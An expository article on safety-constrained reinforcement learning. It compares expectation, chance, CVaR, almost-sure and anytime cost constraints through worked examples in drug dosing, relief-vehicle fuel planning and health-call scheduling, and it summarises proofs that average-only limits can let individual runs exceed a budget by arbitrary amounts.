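# Safety-constrained reinforcement learning in medical treatment, disaster relief and resource management

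## Limits on learned decisions in medicine, relief and resource allocation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions with the greatest total benefit. Safety-constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on those decisions. For example, a dosing program must not overdose one patient even if it treats the next hundred well. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, name medicine, disaster relief and resource management as fields where such limits matter most. They object that the literature deals almost exclusively with limits that hold on average or with high probability, even though a car can run only on the fuel actually in its tank. How well a limit protects a single patient or vehicle depends on its mathematical form.

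### States, actions and rewards

A program that sets insulin doses for a person with diabetes might read, once an hour, the person's glucose level, the time since the last meal and the amount of insulin still active in the body. These readings are the state, and the dose is the action. The state an hour later depends partly on the dose and partly on things outside the program's control, such as exercise. The program also receives a reward, a number that measures how well the hour went, such as one point if glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The horizon is the number of decisions in one run, here 24 for a day. A policy is the rule the program uses to choose an action from what it observes.

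In the customary notation, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also uses, $s$ stands for a state, $a$ for an action, $r$ for a reward and $\pi$ for a policy. With horizon $H$, the aim is a policy with the highest possible value

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs that could happen under $\pi$. The program gets there by acting, recording which actions lead to high totals later on, and making those actions more likely in similar states. "Later on" matters here. Insulin works for hours, so a dose that brings a high reading down nicely by midnight may push glucose dangerously low at three in the morning. A program that looked only at the next reward would never learn to hold back.

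The same scheme fits a relief truck. Its state is its position, load and fuel, its action is the next road to take, and its reward is the supplies it delivers. The scheme also fits the work of ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, so health workers call some of them themselves. According to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025), the programme has about 200,000 women enrolled at any one time and enough staff to make 1,000 live calls a week. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes SAHELI, the system that schedules these calls. SAHELI treats the task as a "restless bandit", in which each woman is a separate decision process that keeps changing whether or not anyone calls her, and the weekly limit on calls links these processes.

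### Costs, budgets and the forms a limit can take

The standard model for such problems is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, a starting state, a horizon, a cost and a budget. The cost is the quantity being limited, such as litres of fuel burnt, units of insulin or calls placed. The budget is the most cost that the policy may incur. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what comes next.

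Subtracting the cost from the reward gives each litre of fuel a fixed value in points. The best policy would then run the tank dry whenever a delivery was worth enough points, even though a stranded truck can make no more deliveries. A budget is meant to rule out that trade, but whether it does depends on which runs, and which moments, the constraint covers. Let $c_t$ be the cost of step $t$ and $C_t=c_1+\dots+c_t$ the running total, so that $C_H$ is the total for a whole run.

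An expectation constraint requires only that the average run stay within budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C_H]\le B.$$

Most algorithms aim to keep the average cost across runs within a budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. Out of 100 runs, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The average is 10, so the policy passes, although 10% of runs have a cost four times the budget.

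A chance constraint caps the probability of an overrun:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[C_H>B]\le\delta.$$

In the example that probability is 0.1, so the policy fails at a tolerance of $\delta=0.05$ and passes at a tolerance of 0.1. The size of the overrun does not affect the result, which would be the same if each of the ten bad runs had a cost of 10,000.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does take size into account. It is the mean cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs, and the constraint is

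$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C_H)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du\;\le\;B,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of runs does not exceed. For the worst tenth of the example this comes to 100, far over budget. For the worst half it is 20, and the policy passes again. A CVaR limit therefore tells one very little until one knows the share, and the notation is a trap. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use $\alpha$ for the confidence level instead of the tail, so their $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}$ is what Tetteh and Fleming call $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$. They also write it in another way,

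$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^{+}\big]\right\},$$

in which $\nu$ settles at the cost where the tail begins and the second term adds the average excess beyond it.

An almost-sure constraint allows no exceptions ("almost surely" is the probability theorist's phrase for "with probability one"):

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[C_H\le B]=1.$$

*Saute RL* (2022) describes an almost-sure constraint, which must hold with probability one, as much stronger than the average and CVaR versions. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference. At each step, a policy can go left, which earns one point and does one point of damage, or go right and stop. Under an almost-sure damage limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then stops. Under an average limit of 5, the best policy goes left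 with probability 5/6 at each step. Since $(5/6)^6\approx 0.33$, about a third of its runs do more than 5 points of damage.

An anytime constraint, the form that McMahan and Zhu introduced, applies the same certainty to the running total:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[C_t\le B\ \text{for every}\ t\le H]=1.$$

McMahan (2024) expresses both of these hard limits as worst cases in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. The almost-sure limit applies to the largest final total over all possible runs, and the anytime limit applies to the largest running total at any time in any possible run.

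Finally, a step-wise limit gives each step its own cap $b_t$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[c_t\le b_t]=1\ \text{for every}\ t.$$

The call quota is purely a step-wise limit. Health workers can place 1,000 calls each week, and unused calls do not carry over. A limit that averaged 1,000 calls a week over the year would permit 1,500 in one week and 500 in the next, but the staff cannot place 1,500 calls in a week. However, a step-wise limit alone may not keep the total within a sensible range. For example, the maximum hourly dose of insulin, repeated for 24 hours, could be far too much for one day.

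Some mixed forms of constraint sound safer than they are. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, lists an anytime version of the chance constraint, which keeps the probability of being over budget below $\delta$ at each time taken separately. This is weaker than keeping the probability of ever being over budget below $\delta$. If a patient's glucose had a 1 per cent chance of being too low in any given hour, and the hours were independent, the chance of at least one such hour in a day would be about 21 per cent. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a joint chance constraint that covers the whole run. They also show that a policy satisfies it if the expected number of unsafe steps stays below $\delta$, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never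 greater than that number. This condition is cautious, since a policy can satisfy the joint constraint without meeting it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the joint and expected-number formulations as related but not equivalent.

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) still constrain the average cost, but they do so throughout a run. After every history that can occur, the expected future cost must lie below a bound for the current state, whereas an anytime constraint limits the cost already accumulated. An easy first half of a trip would therefore not allow a truck to be driven recklessly in the second half.

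### Costs that can be negative

For many problems the difference between an almost-sure and an anytime constraint is empty. If no cost is ever negative, the running total can only stay level or rise:

$$C_1\le C_2\le\dots\le C_H.$$

So if $C_H\le B$ in a given run, every earlier total in that run is also at most $B$. Conversely, an anytime constraint covers the last step, so satisfying it implies $C_H\le B$.

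Wachi and colleagues go further by turning a hard limit on a total into a limit on each step, capped at the remaining budget. Let $\eta_t=B-C_{t-1}$ be the budget left before step $t$. Then $\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t-c_t$, and with non-negative costs the final total is within budget exactly when $c_t\le\eta_t$ at every step. Many methods for hard limits therefore add the remaining budget to what the policy observes, which is called state augmentation. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its cap for each action from both the remaining budget and the remaining steps.

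Refuelling breaks the equivalence. McMahan and Zhu model a filling station as a negative cost. Suppose a truck has a tank of 100 litres and a plan that burns 60 litres, then another 60, and then takes on 50 at a depot. The running totals are 60, 120 and 70. The final figure is within budget, but the truck stopped dead somewhere on the second leg. (The opposite error is possible too. A station that always subtracts 50 litres would overfill a nearly full tank, so the model has to tie the amount to the fuel level.)

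The same applies to drug clearance when the limit is on the amount active in the body. Suppose the ceiling is 5 units of active insulin, and a patient gets 4 units at noon and 4 more at one o'clock. The active amount peaks at nearly 8 units, but the body clears 6 by evening, so the day ends at 2. In cases like these, an almost-sure limit on the final total does not protect the patient from the earlier peak, so the constraint has to hold at every step.

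### Limits on spending and limits on outcomes

The insulin program chooses the dose but only influences the glucose level that follows. Control engineers have long treated inputs and outcomes differently. In model predictive control, a program uses a model to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) puts hard limits on the inputs, which the controller chooses, and a joint chance constraint on the states, which random disturbances also affect. *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees* (2023) makes the same distinction.

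If rainfall has no upper bound, no rule for opening a reservoir's gates can guarantee that the water stays below a given mark. The rule can only make an overflow improbable. An engineer who assumes a largest possible storm can sometimes restore the guarantee, but it then depends on that assumption being correct.

Spending limits can also be broken. *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (2026) points out that most existing controllers of one common type respond to deviations with a strength the designer fixes in advance. A very large disturbance therefore produces a very large input. An insulin rule that gives a fixed number of units per 50 mg/dL above target has the same flaw, since a faulty sensor that reads far too high would trigger far too large a dose. An explicit ceiling on the dose prevents this, and it can hold with certainty because it depends on nothing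 outside the program.

Of the three running cases, the call quota is the easiest limit to enforce because a scheduler can stop at 1,000 calls, though it cannot make anyone keep listening. The truck's fuel limit falls between the other two cases. The planner picks the road, but mud and detours affect how many litres the truck burns, so a hard limit requires a reliable upper bound on fuel use for every road.

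Doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart, has a cumulative dose limit. Pfizer's *Product Information* for the brand Adriamycin gives a recommended lifetime maximum of 550 mg per square metre of body surface, and 450 for people aged 70 or older. A label on file with the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, gives a recommended maximum of 450 to 550, and 400 for high-risk patients, including people over 70. The dose budget is therefore itself a medical judgement, and the two documents differ by 50 mg/m² for patients over 70.

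The US label for Pfizer's *doxorubicin hydrochloride* also recommends an amount per dose: 60 to 75 mg/m² every 21 days when the drug is used alone. At 75 mg/m², seven doses total 525 mg/m², and an eighth would exceed the lifetime limit of 550 mg/m². The constraint cost is never negative, because clearing the drug from the body does not reduce the lifetime total. Earlier treatment with related drugs also counts towards that total, so some patients start with part of the budget already used, and a policy that does not observe this history cannot enforce the limit.

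The dose limit is meant to protect patients from heart muscle disease. Pfizer estimates the probability of the disease at 1 to 2 per cent after a total of 300 mg/m², 3 to 5 per cent after 400, 5 to 8 per cent after 450 and 6 to 20 per cent after 500. A hospital can keep every patient's dose below 450, and some will still develop the disease. A strict limit on the dose therefore acts as a chance constraint on harm. An expectation constraint on the dose would not limit each patient's risk in this way, because an average of 450 would allow one patient to receive 300 and another 600.

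### What different kinds of evidence can show about a limit

Only a proof can establish that a system will never violate a safety constraint, and the proof applies to a mathematical model of that system. For example, a proof that a relief truck will never run out of fuel no longer applies if a washed-out road makes the truck use more fuel than the model allows for.

Benchmark tests run trained policies many times on standard artificial tasks. No number of runs without a violation can prove that a policy will always stay within a hard limit, although a single violation disproves it. After 100 runs without a violation, a true violation rate of nearly 3 per cent is still compatible with the data at 95 per cent confidence. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate each policy on 100 runs, so their figure for the worst tenth is based on only ten runs. Simulations of patients, floods or power grids have the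 same statistical limitation, but they give the constrained quantities a practical meaning, provided that the simulator produces the adverse conditions that would occur in reality.

Hospital records show how patients fared under the treatments their clinicians chose. The effect a different policy would have had on those patients can only be estimated, and the estimate is poor where clinicians seldom chose the doses that the policy prefers. A trial tests the policy directly, usually with staff who can intervene. However, trials are often too small to reveal a rare breach of a limit, and if staff do intervene, the results reflect both their decisions and the policy. Routine use provides far more decisions over a longer period. It can show directly whether a system kept to its weekly quota, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much the system affected patients' outcomes.

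## Mathematical results on limits that hold only on average

### A worked example

Suppose that a patient can tolerate 10 units of toxicity from a round of treatment, and that anything above 10 is an overdose. A strong course costs 20 units and yields a benefit of 10. A mild course costs 10 and yields 4. No treatment costs nothing and yields nothing. All patients are alike and each gets one decision, so a policy amounts to two numbers: the share $p$ of patients who get the strong course and the share $q$ who get the mild one. The best policy under an expectation constraint with a budget of 10 solves

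$$\max_{p,q\ge 0}\;10p+4q\quad\text{subject to}\quad 20p+10q\le 10,\quad p+q\le 1.$$

The strong course yields 0.5 points of benefit per unit of toxicity and the mild course only 0.4, so using the entire average toxicity budget on strong courses gives the most benefit. The solution is $p=1/2$ and $q=0$, which means half the patients get twice the toxicity they can tolerate and the other half get no treatment. The mean toxicity is exactly 10 and the mean benefit is 5. The best policy that overdoses nobody gives everyone the mild course, for a benefit of 4. More data or longer training would not help, because overdosing half the patients is the optimal solution to the problem as posed.

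Lowering the average budget reduces overdoses, but they stop only when the budget is zero and nobody gets any treatment. For an average budget $b$ between 0 and 10, the best policy gives a share $b/20$ of patients the strong course and leaves the rest untreated, so nobody gets the mild course. The mean benefit is $b/2$. At $b=5$, the policy overdoses a quarter of patients. At $b=1$, it overdoses 5% and leaves 95% untreated, for a mean benefit of 0.5, an eighth of what the mild course would achieve.

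A penalty fails for the same reason. If each unit of toxicity subtracts $\lambda$ points from the benefit, the mild course beats no treatment only when $\lambda<0.4$, and it beats the strong course only when $\lambda>0.6$. No $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so a Lagrangian method, which searches for the right $\lambda$, cannot find one that makes the mild course the best choice.

Banning the coin toss that decides who gets the strong course would help in this example, since the strong course for everyone averages 20, but the ban can fail if the policy also observes some harmless detail, such as whether the patient arrived on an odd or an even date. The policy can then give the strong course on odd dates and nothing on even ones, which produces the same averages without a coin toss.

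### The general result

McMahan and Zhu prove the general statement as Corollary 1 of their work on anytime constraints. Optimal policies under expectation constraints, chance constraints and their variants can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrarily large amount. If a designer shrinks the budget until the resulting policy never exceeds the original budget, that policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best safe policy. Both results also hold for approximately optimal policies.

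The proof uses a two-step problem. The first step costs either $B$ or nothing, with equal probability, whatever the policy does. At the second step, the policy can decline or earn $x$ points at a further cost of $B$. A policy that remembers the first cost can accept only when the first step was free, so its total cost is always $B$ and it earns $x/2$ on average. A policy that ignores the first cost and accepts with probability $1/2$ has the same mean cost and earnings, but a quarter of its runs cost $2B$. The two policies are equally good under an expectation constraint. Cutting the budget to $B/2$ prevents the overruns only by forcing the policy to always decline, so it earns nothing.

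McMahan and Zhu make the overrun arbitrarily large by raising the first cost and making it rarer. This weakens the illustration, because the first cost alone then exceeds the budget and no policy could be safe. Scaling the strong course instead avoids this problem. If it costs 1,000 units and yields 500, its return per unit of toxicity is unchanged, and the best policy under the expectation constraint gives it to 1% of patients and leaves 99% untreated. The mean cost and benefit are still 10 and 5, but one patient in a hundred receives a hundred times the tolerable toxicity, even though mild courses for everyone remain available. Raising the cost and benefit further in the same proportion makes the overrun as large as one likes. Only a budget of zero prevents every overdose, and it wastes the entire benefit of the mild course. Multiplying all the benefits by the same factor makes that loss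 arbitrarily large too.

The corollary shows what can happen, but in some problems limiting only the average does no harm. If the mild course yielded 6 points instead of 4, it would offer the better return per unit of toxicity, and the best policy under the original budget of 10 would give it to everyone. Harm arises when the dangerous option offers the better return, for example when a drug does little below a certain dose.

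### The same example with tail constraints

A chance constraint does considerably better than a limit on the average. If at most 5% of patients may exceed 10 units, the best policy gives 5% the strong course and 95% the mild one, for a benefit of $0.05\times 10+0.95\times 4=4.3$. The size of the overdose still doesn't affect the policy, so a strong course of 2,000 units with the same benefit would go to the same 5%.

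Lowering the budget makes the outcome worse here. With the threshold at 9 units, the mild course also counts as a violation, so the best policy still gives 5% of patients the strong course but leaves everyone else untreated, and the benefit falls from 4.3 to 0.5. Lowering the tolerance does help. At a tolerance of $\delta$ the benefit is $4+6\delta$, and at $\delta=0$ the chance constraint becomes a hard limit.

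The remaining form, CVaR, limits the mean of the worst costs. Suppose the worst 5% may average at most 12. If a share $p$ of patients gets the strong course and the rest get the mild one, that mean is

$$\frac{20p+10\,(0.05-p)}{0.05}=10+200p\le 12,$$

so $p$ can be at most 0.01. The policy overdoses 1% of patients and achieves a benefit of 4.06. Size now matters. For a strong course that costs $K$ units, the permitted share is $0.1/(K-10)$, so larger overdoses have to be rarer. They never become impossible, and one patient in 10,000 could still go 1,000 units over. Tightening the limit from 12 to 10 would stop the overdoses in this example, but only because the mild course uses up the whole allowance. If it cost 9 units, the slack would let about 0.45% of patients get the strong course again.

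| Constraint | Strong course | Mild course | Untreated | Mean benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 5 |
| Mean cost at most 1 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.5 |
| At most 5% of patients above 10 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 4.3 |
| Worst 5% of costs average at most 12 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 4.06 |
| No patient above 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 |

Wachi and colleagues observe that requiring constraints to hold with probability one usually lowers the reward. Here, fully protecting every patient lowers it by one point compared with the average limit and by 0.06 points compared with the CVaR limit.

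### Offsets between steps, patients and training episodes

In the example, untreated patients offset overdosed ones in the average. The same thing can happen within one patient's treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies for sepsis and for acute hypotension (a sudden drop in blood pressure) over 96 simulated hours. Its safety limit applies to the mean cost per decision in a run. With a limit of 1, a run of 24 decisions passes if 23 of them cost 0.5 and one costs 12, because the mean is 0.98. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* raises the same objection for driving, where short bursts of unsafe behaviour can fit within an expected budget even though a single bad manoeuvre is enough to cause a crash.

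When the average is taken over patients, those who are harmed may be people a doctor could have identified beforehand. Suppose that one patient in ten has weak kidneys, and that a regimen causes 55 units of harm to each of these patients and 5 to everyone else. The mean is 10, which is within the limit, but the regimen overdoses every patient with weak kidneys. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, trace the problem to the definition of the constraint, which averages over starting states as well as runs, so individual runs can break the limit even under an optimal policy. A separate limit for kidney patients would help, but an average within that group could hide harm in the same way.

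A policy that maximizes total benefit can also harm individual patients. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with four patients who face a choice between surgery and medication at each of two times. The policy with the best total outcome has an average harm rate of one half. The paper is motivated by HIV treatment, where a good overall rate of viral suppression can coexist with patients whose virus stays uncontrolled or whose immune function does not recover. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) concludes that limits that hold only in expectation may not be enough for clinical use when a rare violation is severe, and that checks on single actions and the authority of clinicians may be necessary.

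A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may still limit only average harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy its method selects during learning satisfies the constraint. As the paper makes clear, the probability is over the randomness of the learning process and the constraint is on expected cost, so this is not a chance constraint on harm. A method with this guarantee could almost always settle on the policy that overdoses half the patients.

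The remaining kind of offset occurs between training episodes, and it matters whenever a program learns on real patients or vehicles. Let $J_k$ be the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$. Many proofs about learning bound the sum

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J_k-B)$$

and show that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, so that the violation per episode tends to zero. In this sum, a cautious episode cancels a dangerous one. Take a learner that gives everyone the strong course in odd episodes and nobody any treatment in even ones. Its expected cost alternates between 20 and 0, so the sum returns to zero after every second episode. Its benefit alternates between 10 and 0 and therefore averages 5, the same as the optimum. By these measures the learner has made no mistake at all.

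Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, describe exactly this possibility. "Regret" is the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best policy, and they point out that it can be zero for a learner that is unsafe in every second episode. Their remedy is to count only the positive parts,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(J_k-B,\,0).$$

In the example this sum gains 10 in every odd episode, so it grows in proportion to $K$ and exposes the problem.

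Such alternation happens in practice because a method that adjusts a penalty weight tends to overshoot. Overruns raise the penalty until the policy is too cautious, then the penalty falls and the overruns return. The average of all the policies settles while the latest one keeps swinging. Müller and colleagues add terms to the optimisation that damp the swings, and they prove that the sum of positive parts then grows more slowly than $K$. In their tests on simple problems, methods without these terms did not achieve this slower growth. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already established a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ without such cancellation, though with a method that takes more computation.

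*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that, with high probability, satisfies the constraint in every training episode, so a violation in one episode cannot be offset by a safer one. The method needs a starting policy known to be strictly within the limit, and returns to it whenever it has too little data about that policy. The number of returns grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. But the constraint in each episode is on an expected total, so a ward could apply the method correctly and still overdose half its patients every week, provided that each week's expected cost per patient stayed within the limit.

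### Runs that end when the budget is exceeded

Another approach, called a knapsack constraint, is to stop a run as soon as its cost exceeds the budget. McMahan and Zhu object that the policy keeps the reward it has already collected, which makes unsafe actions attractive. If the reward of the violating step also counts, the best policy in the treatment example gives everyone the strong course. The benefit is 10, but every patient gets an overdose, twice as many as under the expectation constraint. Stopping the run at that point forfeits no reward, because the treatment is already finished. Under the same rule, a relief truck would use the fuel it needed to get home to make its last delivery of the day. A smaller budget does not help, because the policy can still exceed it once per run, by any amount.

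*Sample Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kuang, 2020) uses a related formulation called "hard constrained" reinforcement learning, in which learning stops at the first violation. Kuang sensibly recommends hard constraints for medical treatment and self-driving cars, and soft ones for sponsored search and recommendation. However, what a "hard" constraint guarantees depends on its formal definition, and Kuang's limits the sum of *expected* costs over all training episodes, so low costs for some patients or episodes can still offset high costs for others.

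### Why average limits remain popular

Expectation constraints have one great practical advantage, which is that they are easy to optimise. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that a run is in state $s$ at step $t$ and that the policy then takes action $a$. The best policy solves

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\sum_{t,s,a}x_t(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t,s,a}x_t(s,a)\,c_t(s,a)\le B,$$

together with the known starting state and the requirement that probability flow correctly from each step to the next,

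$$\sum_{a}x_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}x_t(s,a)\,P_t(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $P_t(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. Every line is linear in the unknowns $x_t(s,a)$, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x_t(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x_t(s,a')$. With 24 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions there are 240,000 unknowns, and a second average limit, on money for instance, would add only one more line.

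The treatment problem above is the smallest case of such a program. The method requires a known model, and Kitamura and colleagues consider it impractical for very large problems because the computation grows with the number of states. Practitioners usually use Lagrangian training for those problems. McMahan and Zhu prove that hard limits on a running total have no comparable shortcut in general. Wachi and colleagues describe joint chance constraints as very difficult to solve directly.

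Average limits also suit costs that can be pooled. Suppose the 10 units in the treatment example are money from a shared fund, and toxicity is not an issue. Then one patient can use 20 and another nothing without harm, so the expectation constraint is the right one, and the policy with a benefit of 5 is better than the policy with a benefit of 4.

Even a shared fund is finite, though, and an expected total is not the actual total. Say the fund holds 10,000 units for 1,000 patients, and an independent coin toss decides whether each patient gets the strong course or nothing. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities that each lie in a fixed range, puts the probability of overspending by 10% or more at

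$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\times 1000^2}{1000\times 20^2}\right)=e^{-5}\approx 0.7\%$$

at most. For 100 patients and a fund of 1,000 the same formula gives 61%, which is hardly reassuring. Pooling works when there are many contributions and none is large. An epidemic that made everyone need the strong course at once would break the assumption of independence.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) applies a related inequality to a group of AI programs that write code and share a budget of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. A run has at most 50 steps of up to 6,000 tokens each. If its expected use is within a budget of $B$ tokens, the probability that it uses at least $2B$ is at most $\exp(-2B^2/(50\times 6000^2))$. This bound is about 1 in 67,000 for a budget of 100,000 tokens and 37% for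 a budget of 30,000.

Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone that can draw a lot of power for a moment without harm but must not run out of battery. A cap on power at every step would be needlessly strict, so energy use can be pooled over the steps of one flight. It cannot be pooled across flights, because charge left over from one flight cannot prevent a crash in another.

### From a small average to a probability

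An average limit does give some protection to individuals, and Markov's inequality says how much. If a cost $C$ is never negative, then for any $a>0$

$$\mathbb{P}[C\ge a]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}.$$

The inequality holds because runs with $C\ge a$ contribute at least $a\,\mathbb{P}[C\ge a]$ to the mean. In the treatment example, an average budget of $b$ means that at most a share $b/20$ of patients can get 20 units or more. The best policy overdoses exactly this share, so it is also the worst case that the inequality allows.

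The inequality becomes much more useful when the cost is yes-or-no. Let $U_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let $N=U_1+\dots+U_H$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. A run contains a violation exactly when $N\ge 1$. Setting $a=1$ gives

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{any violation}]=\mathbb{P}[N\ge 1]\le\mathbb{E}[N].$$

This proves the sufficient condition that Wachi and colleagues give for a joint chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds that condition into the cost. An unsafe step costs $1-\delta/H$ and a safe step costs $-\delta/H$, so a run of $H$ steps with $N$ unsafe ones has a total cost of $N-\delta$. Keeping the average total at or below zero ensures that $\mathbb{E}[N]\le\delta$.

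*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) established this link earlier and also shows how easy it is to set the budget too high. Its first version of the constraint requires only an average probability of safety, taken over the steps, of at least $1-\delta$. This is necessary for a safe run but not sufficient. A 5% risk of low glucose in every hour would meet it, even though such risks add up over a day. Capping the average hourly risk at $0.05/24$, or about 0.2%, keeps the risk for the whole day to 5%. This cap depends on the length of the run, so the designer has to fix that length in advance.

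Many learning algorithms also discount later steps, multiplying the cost of each successive step by a further factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which weakens the guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds the additional risk by $\delta T(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma^{T})$, where $T=H-1$. With $\delta=0.05$, $\gamma=0.99$ and 24 steps, this adds about 0.7 percentage points. Over 500 steps, the length of the humanoid robot runs in the same paper, the bound would exceed 1 and provide no guarantee unless the designer tightened the budget.

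Suppose the cost in the treatment example is changed to 1 for an overdose and 0 for anything else. Because there is one decision per patient, the average cost is then the share of patients who get an overdose. An average limit of 0.05 now gives the same policy as the chance constraint, with a benefit of 4.3. A limit of zero gives everyone the mild course, whereas a limit of zero on average toxicity left everyone untreated. McMahan and Zhu acknowledge that avoiding dangerous states altogether is both an expectation constraint and an anytime constraint, with yes-or-no costs and a budget of zero.

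Like any chance constraint, the converted constraint ignores the size of a violation. It can also be overcautious. If low glucose typically lasts six hours once it starts, each bad day adds six unsafe steps to the average, and the policy has to keep bad days about six times rarer than the chance constraint requires. A learner also gets little information from rare events. In the robot experiments, a cost that recorded only whether the whole run had been safe tended to stall learning, so the researchers trained with a smoothed step-by-step cost and an average limit instead.

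When toxicity is cumulative, whether a dose is unsafe depends on the total so far. The linear program above therefore applies to this yes-or-no cost only if the state includes that total.

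## Mathematical results on limits that hold at every moment

### A relief vehicle with four units of fuel

A relief vehicle has 4 units of fuel to last three days. Each day it can make a long trip, which delivers 5 loads and uses either 1 or 3 units of fuel with equal probability, depending on the roads. It can instead make a short trip, which delivers 2 loads and always uses 1 unit, or wait, which delivers nothing and uses no fuel. The hard limit is that the vehicle must never run out of fuel.

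Suppose the dispatcher has to write the whole schedule in advance. The schedule must be safe even if every road turns out badly, so a long trip counts as 3 units of fuel. One long trip and one short trip then use up the tank and deliver 7 loads. Three short trips deliver only 6 loads, and two long trips could need 6 units. Choosing between schedules at random does not help, because every schedule that might be chosen has to be safe, and no safe schedule delivers more than 7 loads.

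A dispatcher who reads the fuel gauge every morning can average 9 loads. The vehicle starts with a long trip. If that trip uses 3 units, the vehicle makes a short trip with the last unit, for a total of 7 loads. If it uses 1 unit, the remaining 3 are enough for another long trip, whatever the roads are like. After the second long trip, the tank either has 2 units left, enough for a short trip and a total of 12 loads, or is empty, for a total of 10. The totals of 7, 12 and 10 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the vehicle never runs out of fuel during a trip.

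McMahan and Zhu prove that the advantage of remembering past costs has no upper limit, using the same two-step problem as in their result on average limits. A policy that does not record the random first cost can stay within budget only by always declining the reward at the second step, however large that reward is. The same argument works for any step whose cost a policy fails to record, as long as another step follows. A policy needs to record only the sum of past costs, because the sum determines how much budget is left.

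### Planning with past spending in the state

McMahan and Zhu turn this observation into a planning method with a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass starts from the initial state with nothing spent. For each reachable pair of state and amount spent, it keeps only the actions whose largest possible cost fits the remaining budget, then lists every pair those actions can lead to. The vehicle has only one state, so its pairs differ only in the fuel spent. Day 1 begins with 0 spent. Waiting leaves the total at 0, a short trip raises it to 1, and a long trip raises it to 1 or 3, so day 2 begins with 0, 1 or 3 spent. Day 3 can begin with anything from 0 to 4 spent, which makes nine pairs over the three days. Day 2 cannot begin with exactly 2 spent, so the method skips that case.

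The backward pass solves the enlarged problem from the last day to the first. Let $V_t(s,C)$ be the best expected reward from step $t$ onwards, in state $s$ with $C$ already spent. Then

$$V_t(s,C)=\max_{a\in A_t(s,C)}\left\{r_t(s,a)+\sum_{s',\,c}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,q_t(c\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s',C+c)\right\},$$

where $q_t(c\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action costs $c$, and $A_t(s,C)$ contains the actions for which $C+c\le B$ for every cost $c$ that can occur. After the last step the value is 0. For the vehicle this gives the following values, each with the best action.

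| Fuel spent so far | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 (long) | 8.5 (long) | 5 (long) |
| 1 | – | 6 (long) | 5 (long) |
| 2 | – | – | 2 (short) |
| 3 | – | 2 (short) | 2 (short) |
| 4 | – | – | 0 (wait) |

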